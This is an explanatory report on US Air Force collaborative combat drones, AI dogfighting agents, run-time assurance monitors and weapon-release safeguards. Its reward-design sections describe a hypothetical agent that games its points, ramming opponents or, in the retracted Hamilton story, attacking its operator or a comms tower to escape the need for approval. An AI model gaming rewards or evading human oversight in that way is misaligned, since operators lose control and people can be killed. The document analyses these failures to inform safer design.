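Crewed fighters flew beside both types of CCA in the summer of 2026 but did not control them (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). In early October, an F-22 pilot became the first to direct one from the air, giving tactical orders to a single YFQ-44A. The F-22 was an obvious choice because the Air Force plans to pair CCAs with it first. The service is considering the F-35A, the F-16 and two versions of the F-15 for later.

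The government was more involved in this test than in the flight a year earlier. Participants included Air Force test units, a government software group and the office that manages the F-22, according to ExecutiveGov. But the "combat tasks" were simulated, and the Air Force did not disclose what they were, which manoeuvres the aircraft flew or whose mission autonomy it used, according to *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026). Shield AI identified the mission autonomy in November, when it announced that its Hivemind software had carried out an F-22 pilot's orders.

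The same announcement disclosed a group flight on 26 October. Several CCAs using Hivemind flew in formation and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). Shield AI did not name the models or give the number of aircraft, so "several" could mean two. If both types took part, the flight would also be good evidence for A-GRA, because one company's software would have flown both. Shield AI mentioned no missile launches or real targets, and the combat was almost certainly simulated.

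Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* describes the two October events as separate tests. A pilot directed a single aircraft in one, and several aircraft coordinated with each other in the other, though Shield AI's public account names no fighter pilot directing them. Kendall's original idea, a pilot calling plays for up to five aircraft, requires pilot direction and coordination between aircraft at the same time, as well as a pilot with enough attention to spare.

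### Emerald Flag

The next step is Emerald Flag, an exercise in Florida. Two YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As flew there from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, according to Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*. The Air Force confirmed their departure on 3 December and published no results in the following days.

The trip covered about 1,550 nautical miles (1,785 miles), and neither type can refuel in the air. A nonstop flight would fit the published combat radius of more than 700 nautical miles, though a one-way trip is easier than flying out, fighting and coming back.

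Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations at the Experimental Operations Unit, said in September that the aircraft would join a small offensive mission with older and newer crewed fighters. They would also go through the whole sequence of an attack "live" for the first time. "Live" presumably means with real aircraft in the air instead of a simulator, and does not imply live missiles.

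Bartlett said that he wanted to learn whether pilots come to trust the aircraft, and whether the radio and "the button I push to say 'target'" work properly. The remark suggests that a person will designate targets by hand, at least in this exercise. It also shows that some basic questions are still open six months after the production decision. Emerald Flag suits such questions because it concentrates on communications between many kinds of aircraft, whereas the October flight involved only two.

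### What "semi-autonomous" tells the public

The Air Force nearly always describes the CCA as "semi-autonomous", which conveys that people give the orders and software does the flying. That is true of every flight described above, but the term covers quite different amounts of discretion for the software. The Air Force applied it to the YFQ-42A's flight in February, when the aircraft followed precise commands from the ground, and to the YFQ-44A in October, when the software had to turn a general order into tactics.

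The Navy describes autonomy differently from the Air Force. Veronica Wesson, who works on the Navy project, called the target drone at Point Mugu "a fully autonomous aircraft", although it was defending areas that a virtual fighter had assigned to it. The drone was flown by Hivemind, the same software that flies the "semi-autonomous" YFQ-44A. Both descriptions are defensible, because Wesson was probably referring to how the drone flew, while the Air Force usually emphasises who gives the orders. But a reader who relied on the labels alone would think that the Navy had the more independent aircraft.

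The term also has a narrower official meaning in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that engages only targets a human operator has selected. An aircraft can be semi-autonomous in the everyday sense without meeting that definition, for example if its pilot can order it to attack any fighter in a given area. The press releases use the word without mentioning the directive, so they don't show which sense the Air Force means.

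The promise that a person decides on every weapon release is more specific. In the same statement, the U.S. Air Force said that the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times". That can't be literally true if an enemy jams the data link, unless orders given beforehand count as control. The Air Force could clear up most of this ambiguity by stating whether a pilot must name each target and how long an approval remains valid, which wouldn't reveal anything about radar or stealth.

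## How well do AI pilots fight, and how do we know?

AI pilots have beaten expert human pilots in simulated gun fights and have flown a real F-16 in mock dogfights against a crewed one. The Pentagon has withheld the score of the F-16 dogfights. The Air Force wants CCAs mainly for combat with long-range missiles, and the published win rates for that kind of combat come from simulators.

### How software learns to fight

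The best-known AI pilots learned through reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. At each moment the software, called the agent, receives a *state*, a list of numbers describing the situation, and picks an *action*, such as moving the stick. The simulator works out what happens next and returns a *reward*, a number that is high for good results and negative for bad ones. The agent's rule for turning states into actions is its *policy*, which is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely.

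The aim is a policy with the highest expected total reward, which is the average over all the ways a fight could go:

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here E means the average, each r is the reward at one step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Lockheed Martin built such an agent for the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated contest that DARPA held in 2019 and 2020. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent. Its inputs included the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, and it set the F-16's throttle, rudder and other controls 50 times a second. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, a reward one second away counted for about 60 percent of its value, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1 percent.

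A second layer gave the agent the longer planning horizon it needed. Three policies flew the aircraft. One manoeuvred to get behind the opponent, and the other two went for shots, one aggressively and one cautiously. A fourth policy chose among them ten times a second. It used the same γ but took fewer steps per second, so a reward ten seconds away still counted for about 37 percent of its full value.

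An agent rewarded only for hitting its opponent learns slowly, because an untrained agent may never hit anything. Engineers therefore often add smaller rewards, such as one for pointing the nose at the opponent. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), who organised the contest, warn in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that this "reward shaping" tends to encourage unintended behaviour. They trained their own agents on easy tasks that gradually became harder, and had each agent practise against earlier versions of itself.

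### What a careless reward can teach

Suppose a designer gives an agent 100 points for shooting down its opponent and takes away 100 if the opponent shoots it down. The designer thinks of collisions as clumsy flying and takes away only 20 points for one. The agent now meets an opponent head-on and has two options, with these invented chances:

| Outcome | Points | Fly straight at the opponent | Turn off and circle behind |
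|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots down the opponent | +100 | 80% | 55% |
| Opponent shoots it down | −100 | 5% | 15% |
| Collision | −20 | 15% | 0% |
| No result | 0 | 0% | 30% |
| **Expected reward** | | **72** | **40** |

The first option earns 80 − 5 − 3 = 72 points on average, so training will push the agent to fly straight at its opponent, even though it will collide in about one fight in seven. This happens because the designer's scoring rules reward the wrong behaviour, not because the software is faulty.

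Raising the collision penalty to 100, the same as for being shot down, lowers the first option only to 60 points. The penalty has to exceed 233 before circling scores higher. But if the penalty is very large, the agent would learn to stay away from the enemy altogether. At 10,000 points, even a 1-in-200 chance of a collision while circling would subtract 50 points on average, more than the manoeuvre gains.

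Whether an AI pilot should risk its aircraft to shoot down an enemy depends on the mission. A commander might willingly trade a cheap uncrewed aircraft for an enemy fighter, but not if a crewed F-22 is flying nearby. The people who write the AI's training reward make part of that decision long before take-off.

Similarly, the winning agent in AlphaDogfight, from a small Maryland company called Heron Systems, flew straight at its opponents while firing and sometimes turned away within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *machine beats man in air combat simulations*. In training, human pilots normally have to stay at least 500 feet apart to prevent accidents. Keeping that distance also makes sense in war, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage.

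In Lockheed Martin's agent, only the policy that manoeuvred for position had a penalty for getting too close to the opponent. The two shooting policies had no such penalty and learned to attack from every side, including head-on. Pope and colleagues list gunfire and flying below 1,000 feet as the ways an aircraft could lose health in the simulator, so a near miss did no damage.

### AlphaDogfight: five wins out of five

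Eight teams entered the contest: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. They had less than a year to prepare. In the final, in August 2020, Heron beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4. Its agent then fought five simulated dogfights against an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and lost all five without firing a shot. He lasted longest in the fifth by making hard evasive turns.

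Five fights against one pilot are a small sample. An agent that wins only 55 percent of its fights would win five in a row about one time in 20. But Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a Weapons Instructor Course graduate 5–0, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

A better reason for caution is that the contest favoured the AI agents. They received the opponent's position, speed and orientation without any sensor error. The organisers tried to give Banger the same information, but he had to read it off a display while flying.

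The weapons also favoured the agents. The aircraft had only guns, which the simulator modelled as a cone, two degrees wide, extending from the nose of each aircraft, rather than tracking individual bullets. Any opponent inside the cone at a range of 500 to 3,000 feet took damage. The damage per second was (3,000 − distance in feet) ÷ 2,500, so it was highest at 500 feet. This rewarded precise aim at close range, which suited agents that could correct their aim 50 times a second and had no fear of a collision.

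Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the contest for DARPA, said the AI had consistently beaten a human "in this limited environment", according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). He also warned that the agent might have exploited "some weird digital artifact" of the simulation, The Next Web (2020) reported. The result is good evidence that software can out-aim and out-turn an expert when it knows exactly where everything is, but much weaker evidence that it can find, identify or outwit an enemy.

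### The fights in a real F-16

The follow-on programme, Air Combat Evolution, put the agents into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to fly like other aircraft. AI agents first flew it in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). By September 2023 it had made 21 test flights for the programme.

That September the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The testers began with defensive set-ups, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the two jets came within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour during the nose-to-nose passes. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart.

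Two safety pilots sat in the X-62A, ready to take over, but they never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The agents also broke none of the training rules, a clear change from Heron's near-collisions in 2020. This may be partly because separate software kept the jet within safe limits, a kind of safeguard that the next section covers.

Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software over the 21 flights. They reprogrammed the agents almost daily and could switch between versions of an agent in mid-air, so the flights were not 21 tests of the same finished AI pilot.

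Nobody outside the programme knows who won the DARPA dogfights between an AI and a human pilot, because officials withheld the win-loss ratio for "national security reasons", according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, the programme's manager, said the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely, and that asking who won doesn't capture that. He has a point, because the score is a poor measure of skill when one side starts at a disadvantage. But the officials could have published the score along with the starting positions. Without either, the flights show that the AI could dogfight safely, but not how well it fought.

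Hefron also acknowledged gaps between simulated and real flights. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force's test pilot school, said the agents had sometimes behaved differently than the testers expected.

In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Kendall rode in the X-62A while AI flew it at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The flight showed that the Air Force was confident in the aircraft's safety.

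### Real sensors and more aircraft

The X-62A's early tests left out much of what makes air combat hard. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists real sensors, contested surroundings and uncooperative opponents among the missing elements.

The Air Force has since begun to fill the first gap. In April 2026 the X-62A carried an infrared sensor, which detects the heat of other aircraft, and used its data to intercept a real T-38 training jet. D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that it made 27 intercepts in eight flights. In earlier tests the agents worked from simulated target data, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

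This is real progress because live sensor data is often noisy and incomplete, as New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains. But an intercept here means flying into a good position behind or near the target, which is only one part of a fight. Lockheed Martin doesn't say whether any attempts failed. Even if all 27 succeeded, the true failure rate could still be around 10 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The X-62A is due to get a radar next, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

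The X-62A is a single aircraft, so the Air Force is converting six F-16s into additional test aircraft under its VENOM programme. They made their first check flights in June 2026 and first flights under AI control in July, with pilots aboard to monitor the software, according to DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026). A pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch. DARPA (2026) says that engineers automated the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, which should make it easier to convert more F-16s.

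DARPA plans to use this fleet for Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), its programme on combat between several aircraft beyond visual range. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general and the programme's manager, said in July 2026 that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs in the confusion of war and how far people can trust it.

### Beyond visual range

Long-range fights have gradually become the main form of air combat as missiles and sensors have improved, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024). A good dogfighter could do badly in them, because the pilot has only a few missiles and incomplete information, and has to decide when to fire, how long to keep guiding a missile and when to run from an enemy's.

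Such fights are also harder to learn from, because the results of a decision arrive late. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) describes a simulated case in which a missile fired from 16 nautical miles took 28 to 36 seconds to hit. By then the agent had made dozens more decisions, and the training method has to identify which of them affected the result.

Sun and Tan, one of whom works at China's Air Force Engineering University, published the simulator for other researchers to use. On one computer, it runs one-against-one fights about 104 times faster than real time. Every 0.4 seconds, the agent chooses one of 15 changes of heading, 15 of altitude and 9 of speed, and decides whether to fire, which gives 4,050 possible actions. Conventional control software then flies the aircraft. The built-in opponents follow scripts that range from flying straight ahead to attacking aggressively.

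Researchers trained a policy only on a simulated F-16, then tested it on four other simulated aircraft without retraining it. After they adapted the control software to each aircraft, the policy won an average of 45.5 percent of its fights. This isn't necessarily a losing record, because fights can end in a draw. The result suggests, though only in simulation, that tactics can partly carry over between aircraft. That matters for the CCA because the Air Force wants to run the same mission software on different types.

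The agent learns when to fire, but the simulator picks the target and the weapon, and no person approves the shot. An agent trained this way might do worse if a human had to decide on every weapon release, as the Air Force has promised. It would have learned tactics that rely on firing at once, whereas a CCA might have to hold a good position for several seconds while it waits for the pilot's answer.

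Aircraft that fight as a team must also divide up the work. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026) addresses this in two-against-two fights. The upper level of its software gives each aircraft a tactical role, and the lower level decides how to carry it out. The method also represents the relations between the aircraft as a network, so that each can respond to what the others are doing. It reached a peak win rate of 87 percent during 2,500 training fights, well ahead of methods that train each aircraft separately.

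The comparison with the other methods is more informative than the 87 percent itself, which is the highest win rate reached during training. The same agents might do worse against unfamiliar opponents. Win rates from different simulators also can't be compared, because each simulator has its own aircraft, missiles and opponents.

The rules of these simulated fights can also be artificial. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) uses an arena of 200 by 100 kilometres and gives each aircraft four missiles. Any aircraft that touches the edge counts as destroyed, and the side with more surviving aircraft after 15 minutes wins. A pair that shoots down one opponent early can therefore win by avoiding combat until time runs out. In a real war, that might leave the other enemy aircraft free to attack a tanker.

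### Why a simulated win may not carry over

Small errors can change the result of a fight. Pope and colleagues found that the same agent sometimes won on one type of computer chip and lost on another. The chips' outputs differed by only about one part in a million, but the agent made 50 decisions a second and the differences built up. Rounding the numbers made the agent behave consistently on both chips. Real sensors make far larger errors. An infrared sensor, for example, measures direction much better than distance. Engineers can prepare an agent by adding random errors during training, which Lockheed Martin planned to do next, but they have to guess what the errors will look like.

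An enemy will also cause errors on purpose, for example by jamming a radar, releasing flares to confuse a heat sensor or sending decoys ahead of its fighters. If a learned policy reacts predictably to a certain pattern, an opponent who discovers the pattern can use it to lure the aircraft into a trap. The T-38 in the April tests gave the X-62A a real target to find, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that the T-38's pilot tried to deceive the sensor.

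Even an honest opponent can cause an AI pilot trouble by flying in an unfamiliar way. One late version of Lockheed Martin's agent won 58 and lost 15 of 100 simulated fights against an early version of itself. Against one of its own shooting policies flying alone, it won only 38 and lost 26. Heron tried to avoid such weaknesses by training its final agent against 102 others with different rewards and networks, Tech Monitor reports. This is sensible, but a team that builds all the opponents itself may leave the same tactics out of all of them. American engineers know only in part how Chinese pilots train and fight.

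Rare events are the hardest to test for. To be reasonably sure that a dangerous mistake happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 fights, testers would need about 30,000 fights without one. Only a simulator can provide that many, and it contains only the events its designers thought to include.

More realistic simulators help, but they also make learning harder. Greco (2026) found that agents trained in more realistic simulated dogfights became less stable and more sensitive to details of the reward. High win rates in simple simulators may therefore overstate how well the same methods would work in more realistic ones.

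### Learned tactics and written rules

Software can also fight by following rules that people wrote. The AlphaDogfight organisers built one such opponent. If it detected an enemy closing in from behind, for example, it could slow down sharply so that the enemy overshot. Engineers can read a rule like that, predict its effect and correct it. But somebody has to foresee each situation, and a clever opponent can learn the rules. A learned policy can find tactics that nobody thought of, as Heron's did, but it is a large network of numbers, so it is hard to work out why it chose a particular move.

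Certification is a practical obstacle to using learned software in service. Valpiani said in the programme's 2024 video that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine learning for systems on which safe flight depends. An aircraft maker that needs approval soon therefore has good reason to rely mostly on hand-written rules. It could still use machine learning for limited tasks, such as choosing between manoeuvres that engineers have already approved.

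The CCA is linked to AI pilots trained by machine learning through Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems in 2021. Shield AI's Hivemind software now flies the YFQ-44A and has also flown the X-62A in combat manoeuvres. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder, told TWZ in 2024 that the company's fighter AI won 99.9 percent of its engagements. Tseng has a commercial interest in the claim, and the figure means little unless we know the opponents and the rules.

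None of this shows that the CCA uses learned tactics. Written rules could handle patrolling an area, flying in formation and moving into position against a distant target, so the publicly reported flights could have used either kind of software, or a mixture. Learned tactics may become more likely as DARPA's work matures, because the agency expects AIR to support CCA programmes. Their use could also differ between aircraft, or change whenever the Air Force swaps the software.

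## What can fail, and what stops a failure from becoming an unintended attack?

A YFQ-42A crashed on 6 April 2026, shortly after taking off from an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. It was the CCA programme's first known flight accident, according to AIAA's *GA-ASI YFQ-42A CCA Prototype Crashes During California Test Flight* (2026). General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), published the same day, reported that nobody was hurt and that the company had paused test flights. On 21 May, General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributed the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

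The CCA needed a new autopilot that could turn it sharply without overstressing the airframe. General Atomics' standard autopilot has flown 9.3 million hours, but on long-endurance drones that don't manoeuvre hard. *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026) reports that the company's David Alexander said the new autopilot had made only about 43 flights. Even 43 flights without a failure could not have ruled out a failure rate of nearly 7 percent.

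Trimble describes the autopilot as an "inversion" type. Such software starts with the required motion and uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to calculate the control movements that will produce it. If the balance point is wrong in the model, those movements will raise the nose too much or too little. Just after take-off, an aircraft is slow and has almost no height in which to recover. The public statements don't say how large the error was or why ground tests missed it.

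Flights resumed on 20 May, after a joint review with the Air Force and a software fix. Colonel Timothy Helfrich said the episode supported the service's choice to accept risk in testing instead of in operations, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*. That is reasonable over a desert with nobody aboard, but a similar fault near crewed aircraft could kill someone. The Air Force ordered the aircraft into production four weeks after flights resumed, and by September it was flying with crewed fighters (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*).

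The crash is not evidence about targeting, because it involved the autopilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that the autopilot is part of flight autonomy, which is separate from the mission autonomy that Shield AI and Collins supply. The aircraft had barely left the runway and had no target to choose. One bad number can also make targeting software go wrong, but we cannot estimate from this crash how often that would happen.

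### A backup that takes over in time

Run-time assurance limits the damage when complicated software goes wrong. A simple, trusted monitor watches the aircraft and overrides the main software when the aircraft is about to break a safety limit. In May 2016 such a system saved a student pilot who had passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The jet's automatic ground-avoidance system then rolled it level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the incident and explains the mathematics.

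Let x be the state of the aircraft, such as its height and speed. A function h(x) measures how much room is left for a recovery, and the *safe set* is every state in which h(x) ≥ 0. The backup must take over before h falls below zero. An aircraft can leave the safe set before anything has visibly gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything but can no longer stop.

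Suppose a CCA has to stay above an altitude floor and is descending at 100 metres per second. The backup needs half a second to act, and then accelerates the aircraft upwards at 40 metres per second squared. This is roughly the five-g pull that the F-16 system uses. The aircraft drops 100 × 0.5 = 50 metres during the delay and another 100² ÷ (2 × 40) = 125 metres before it stops descending, so it needs 175 metres. If z is the height above the floor and v the rate of descent,

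h(x) = z − 0.5v − v²/80

At 300 metres above the floor, h is 125 and the main software can fly the aircraft without restriction. At 175 metres, h is zero, so the backup must have taken over by then. An aircraft descending twice as fast needs 600 metres, because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

The result depends on the numbers in the formula. If the aircraft is heavier than the monitor's settings allow for and can manage only 30 metres per second squared, it needs about 217 metres. A backup that starts at 175 metres would then let it sink about 42 metres below the floor. This could happen if the monitor used the same wrong weight as the YFQ-42A's autopilot.

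The monitor doesn't need to know how the main software makes its decisions, so it also suits learned combat software, which engineers find hard to inspect. The best public test on a fighter took place in September 2024, on the X-62A. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, had a human pilot try to break the limits on purpose. Their system blends two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

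λ rises from close to 0 far from a limit, where the pilot has control, to 1 at the limit, where the backup has control. In one test the pilot tried to fly the jet above a 22,700-foot ceiling and below an 18,700-foot floor, and in others he tried to turn it across a boundary on the map. The height and boundary limits held in all 14 tests.

The limit on g-forces held less well. The jet exceeded it by fractions of a g because its controls respond in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The jet also bobbed up and down near the floor while the pilot and the backup worked against each other. The model left out wind. Singletary runs 3Laws, which develops this kind of safety technology, so he has an interest in the result. The tests are still good evidence that simple limits can restrain a pilot who pushes against them, and there is no obvious reason why they couldn't restrain a program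 that does the same.

Pilots may switch off a monitor that intervenes too often. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the F-16 system off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. A safeguard on weapons would face the same problem if it blocked too many legitimate shots.

### Why the target is different

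Engineers can write a height limit as a formula because instruments measure height and the recovery follows known physics. Deciding that an aircraft is hostile and may lawfully be attacked is different, because no instrument measures hostility. Software or a person has to infer it from a radar echo, a flight path, radio signals and other crews' reports, any of which can mislead. Whether an attack is lawful also depends on judgements about the circumstances, such as the danger to civilians.

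An engineer could still write h(x) = p − 0.99, where p is the estimated probability that the target is hostile, and have a monitor block any shot when h is below zero. Even if the monitor worked perfectly, it would guarantee only that the estimate was at least 0.99, and the estimate comes from the same sensors and software that may be wrong.

Even when identification software is accurate, many of its "hostile" labels can be wrong if most aircraft nearby are harmless. In an invented example, 5 of the 100 aircraft in an area are hostile. The software labels 99 percent of the hostile aircraft correctly and wrongly labels 1 percent of the others as hostile. On average, it produces 4.95 correct "hostile" labels and 0.95 false ones, so about one in six is wrong. That proportion rises as the share of hostile aircraft falls.

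Pulling up is almost always a safe backup action, but holding fire may let an enemy shoot down a friendly crew. Once the missile is launched, a monitor on the aircraft may be unable to undo a mistake.

### What the usual safeguards can do

Designers can still limit the decision. The table covers the main limits, but the CCA may not use all of them in this form.

| Safeguard | What it can do | What it cannot do |
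|---|---|---|
| Geographic limit | Keep the aircraft out of certain airspace and block shots outside an agreed area | Tell friend from enemy inside the area |
| Time limit | Cancel a permission that has become out of date | Prevent a mistake while the permission lasts |
| Weapon lock | Stop the mission software from firing without valid consent | Judge whether the person consented to the right target |
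| Positive identification | Require agreed evidence before an attack | Make that evidence reliable |

A geographic limit has to allow for the missile's reach and the target's movement, not just the aircraft's position, because a long-range missile can fly well beyond the boundary. Time limits are also hard to set. In two minutes, the two jets in the earlier intercept example would get 32 nautical miles closer, so even a two-minute permission may outlast the situation in which the pilot gave it. A shorter permission would require the pilot to confirm more often, over a link that may not work.

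Positive identification is better at confirming friends than enemies, though it sounds the most reassuring of the four. Military aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio query. A correct answer is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy. The equipment may have failed, the crew may have switched it off, or the aircraft may be an airliner, which doesn't carry the military codes. A CCA pilot far from the target could not check by eye, and even pilots who can do so make mistakes. In April 1994 two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot both down, killing 26 people.

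### When the link fails

A person can approve each shot only if the link to the aircraft works, and some links are getting longer. In May 2026 an F-35 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20, the CCA stand-in, through a satellite in low orbit, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*. A satellite lets a pilot direct an aircraft beyond the horizon, but it also gives an enemy another target to jam or attack.

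The Mitchell Institute (2026) warns that fixed command centres are predictable targets. It recommends that the Air Force add communications relays on tankers, cheap drones that form a network near the fighting, and mobile sensors on the ground. Extra routes for messages make a complete loss of communications less likely, though heavy jamming could still cut off an aircraft that has flown far ahead.

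Someone therefore has to decide before take-off what the aircraft will do if it stops receiving signals. Many drones are already programmed to fly home if they lose their link, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force*. DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment* describes software meant to let existing drones keep operating instead when communications are disrupted. Penney (2022), in *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations*, called for both resilient links and plans for working without them.

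Returning to base is the cautious choice for an aircraft that loses contact, but it would let an enemy drive aircraft away by jamming their communications. Friendly air defences could also mistake a silent jet flying towards their base for an attacker. An aircraft that continues its mission can still serve as a sensor or a decoy. It can hold fire in either case, so the Air Force can decide where it flies separately from whether it may shoot.

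The hardest case is a link that fails after the pilot has given permission but before the aircraft fires. If the permission stands, the pilot can't cancel it when another crew recognises the target as friendly. If it lapses at once, an enemy can protect himself by jamming the link at the right moment. The designers could compromise by letting the permission last for ten seconds after the link fails. The two jets in the example above would get less than three miles closer in that time, but the aircraft could still fire by mistake.

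The Air Force has not published its rule on whether a CCA may fire when its link is jammed. In its account of the weapons tests, which Breaking Defense quotes, it promised that a human keeps authority over weapon release "throughout development and testing", which doesn't cover a war. Its broader promise that CCAs will not fire autonomously suggests that a jammed CCA would hold fire, unless an order given before the jamming began still counts. In a war with heavy jamming, a hold-fire rule would stop many CCAs from firing just when the crewed fighters most needed their missiles, giving commanders a strong reason to relax it.

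### The drone that "killed" its operator

The best-known story about military AI going wrong also involves what an aircraft may do when it can't receive orders. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites but needed a person's final approval for each attack. In his account, the drone killed the operator when the operator refused approval. When the trainers began deducting points for that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

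None of this happened, even in a simulation. Air Force Times (2023) reported that an Air Force spokesperson denied on 2 June that the service had run any such test. Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) points out that both the story and the denial came from the Air Force. TWZ's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”* questions whether the headquarters press office would have known about an obscure test. But Hamilton's correction carries more weight than the official denial because he was the one who told the story.

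He also said that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. Suppose, for example, that ten missile sites are worth 100 points each and the operator forbids attacks on five. Obeying earns 500 points. Killing the operator and destroying all ten sites earns 1,000 points minus the penalty for the killing, or 700 if that penalty is 300. Obeying scores higher only if the penalty exceeds 500. But destroying the tower instead of killing the operator still earns the full 1,000, because nobody thought to penalise it.

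TWZ asked why a designer would deduct points for attacking friendly forces instead of making such an attack impossible. The difference matters because software trained on points may learn to attack anyway if the attack gains more points than the penalty removes, as with the collision penalty for AI pilots. A weapon lock outside the learned software would block the attack however many points it earned. The drone in the story evidently had no such lock, because it could fire at the operator without the operator's approval.

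A different rule for lost links would also have made the attack on the tower pointless. The attack helps the drone score points only if the drone may fire when it receives no message. If it must treat a lost link as a refusal, cutting the link leaves it with fewer permitted targets. The designer could also remove the incentive by giving no points for a site destroyed without permission.

An agent could learn this behaviour only in a simulator that lets it hit the operator and the tower. A simulated dogfight between two jets includes neither as a target, so the story is a useful warning about rewards but a poor guide to what current combat software is likely to do.

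### False data and intruders

An enemy may leave the link working and feed the aircraft false information. For example, false satellite navigation signals could make a CCA miscalculate its position, and then a geographic limit would keep it inside the wrong area. Hobbs and colleagues recommend "reasonableness checks", which reject data outside a plausible range. Software can easily reject a jump of 10 kilometres in one second, because an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second can't move that far. A false signal that drifts by one metre per second is much harder to notice, and after half an hour it has moved the apparent position by 1.8 kilometres. A second source of position helps if the same deception can't affect both.

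Safeguards can also act on bad data. If a faulty navigation sensor indicated that an F-16 was upside down, the jet's ground-avoidance system could roll it over and pull it into the ground. The designers therefore required the system not to intervene when equipment it depends on has failed. A weapon lock, by contrast, needs to keep blocking release after a fault, because it is usually safer for the missile to stay on the aircraft.

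Decoys and misleading signals can also fool the software that recognises targets. In 2022 Hamilton called AI "very brittle" and easy to trick, but he was speaking generally. No detailed public test shows how well the CCA's software resists deception.

An intruder in the network could even send a false order to attack. Encryption and digital signatures help the aircraft reject orders from an unknown sender, and a counter or time stamp can help it reject a real order that an enemy has recorded and sent again. These measures don't help if the intruder controls the pilot's equipment, because the false order then carries a valid signature. Someone could also alter the software at a supplier before the Air Force installs it.

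Six companies hold contracts for mission autonomy, which gives the Air Force more suppliers to protect. A separate weapon lock would limit what a corrupted update could do. No public account describes an intrusion into a CCA, though the Air Force might well keep one secret.

### Updates that arrive faster than tests

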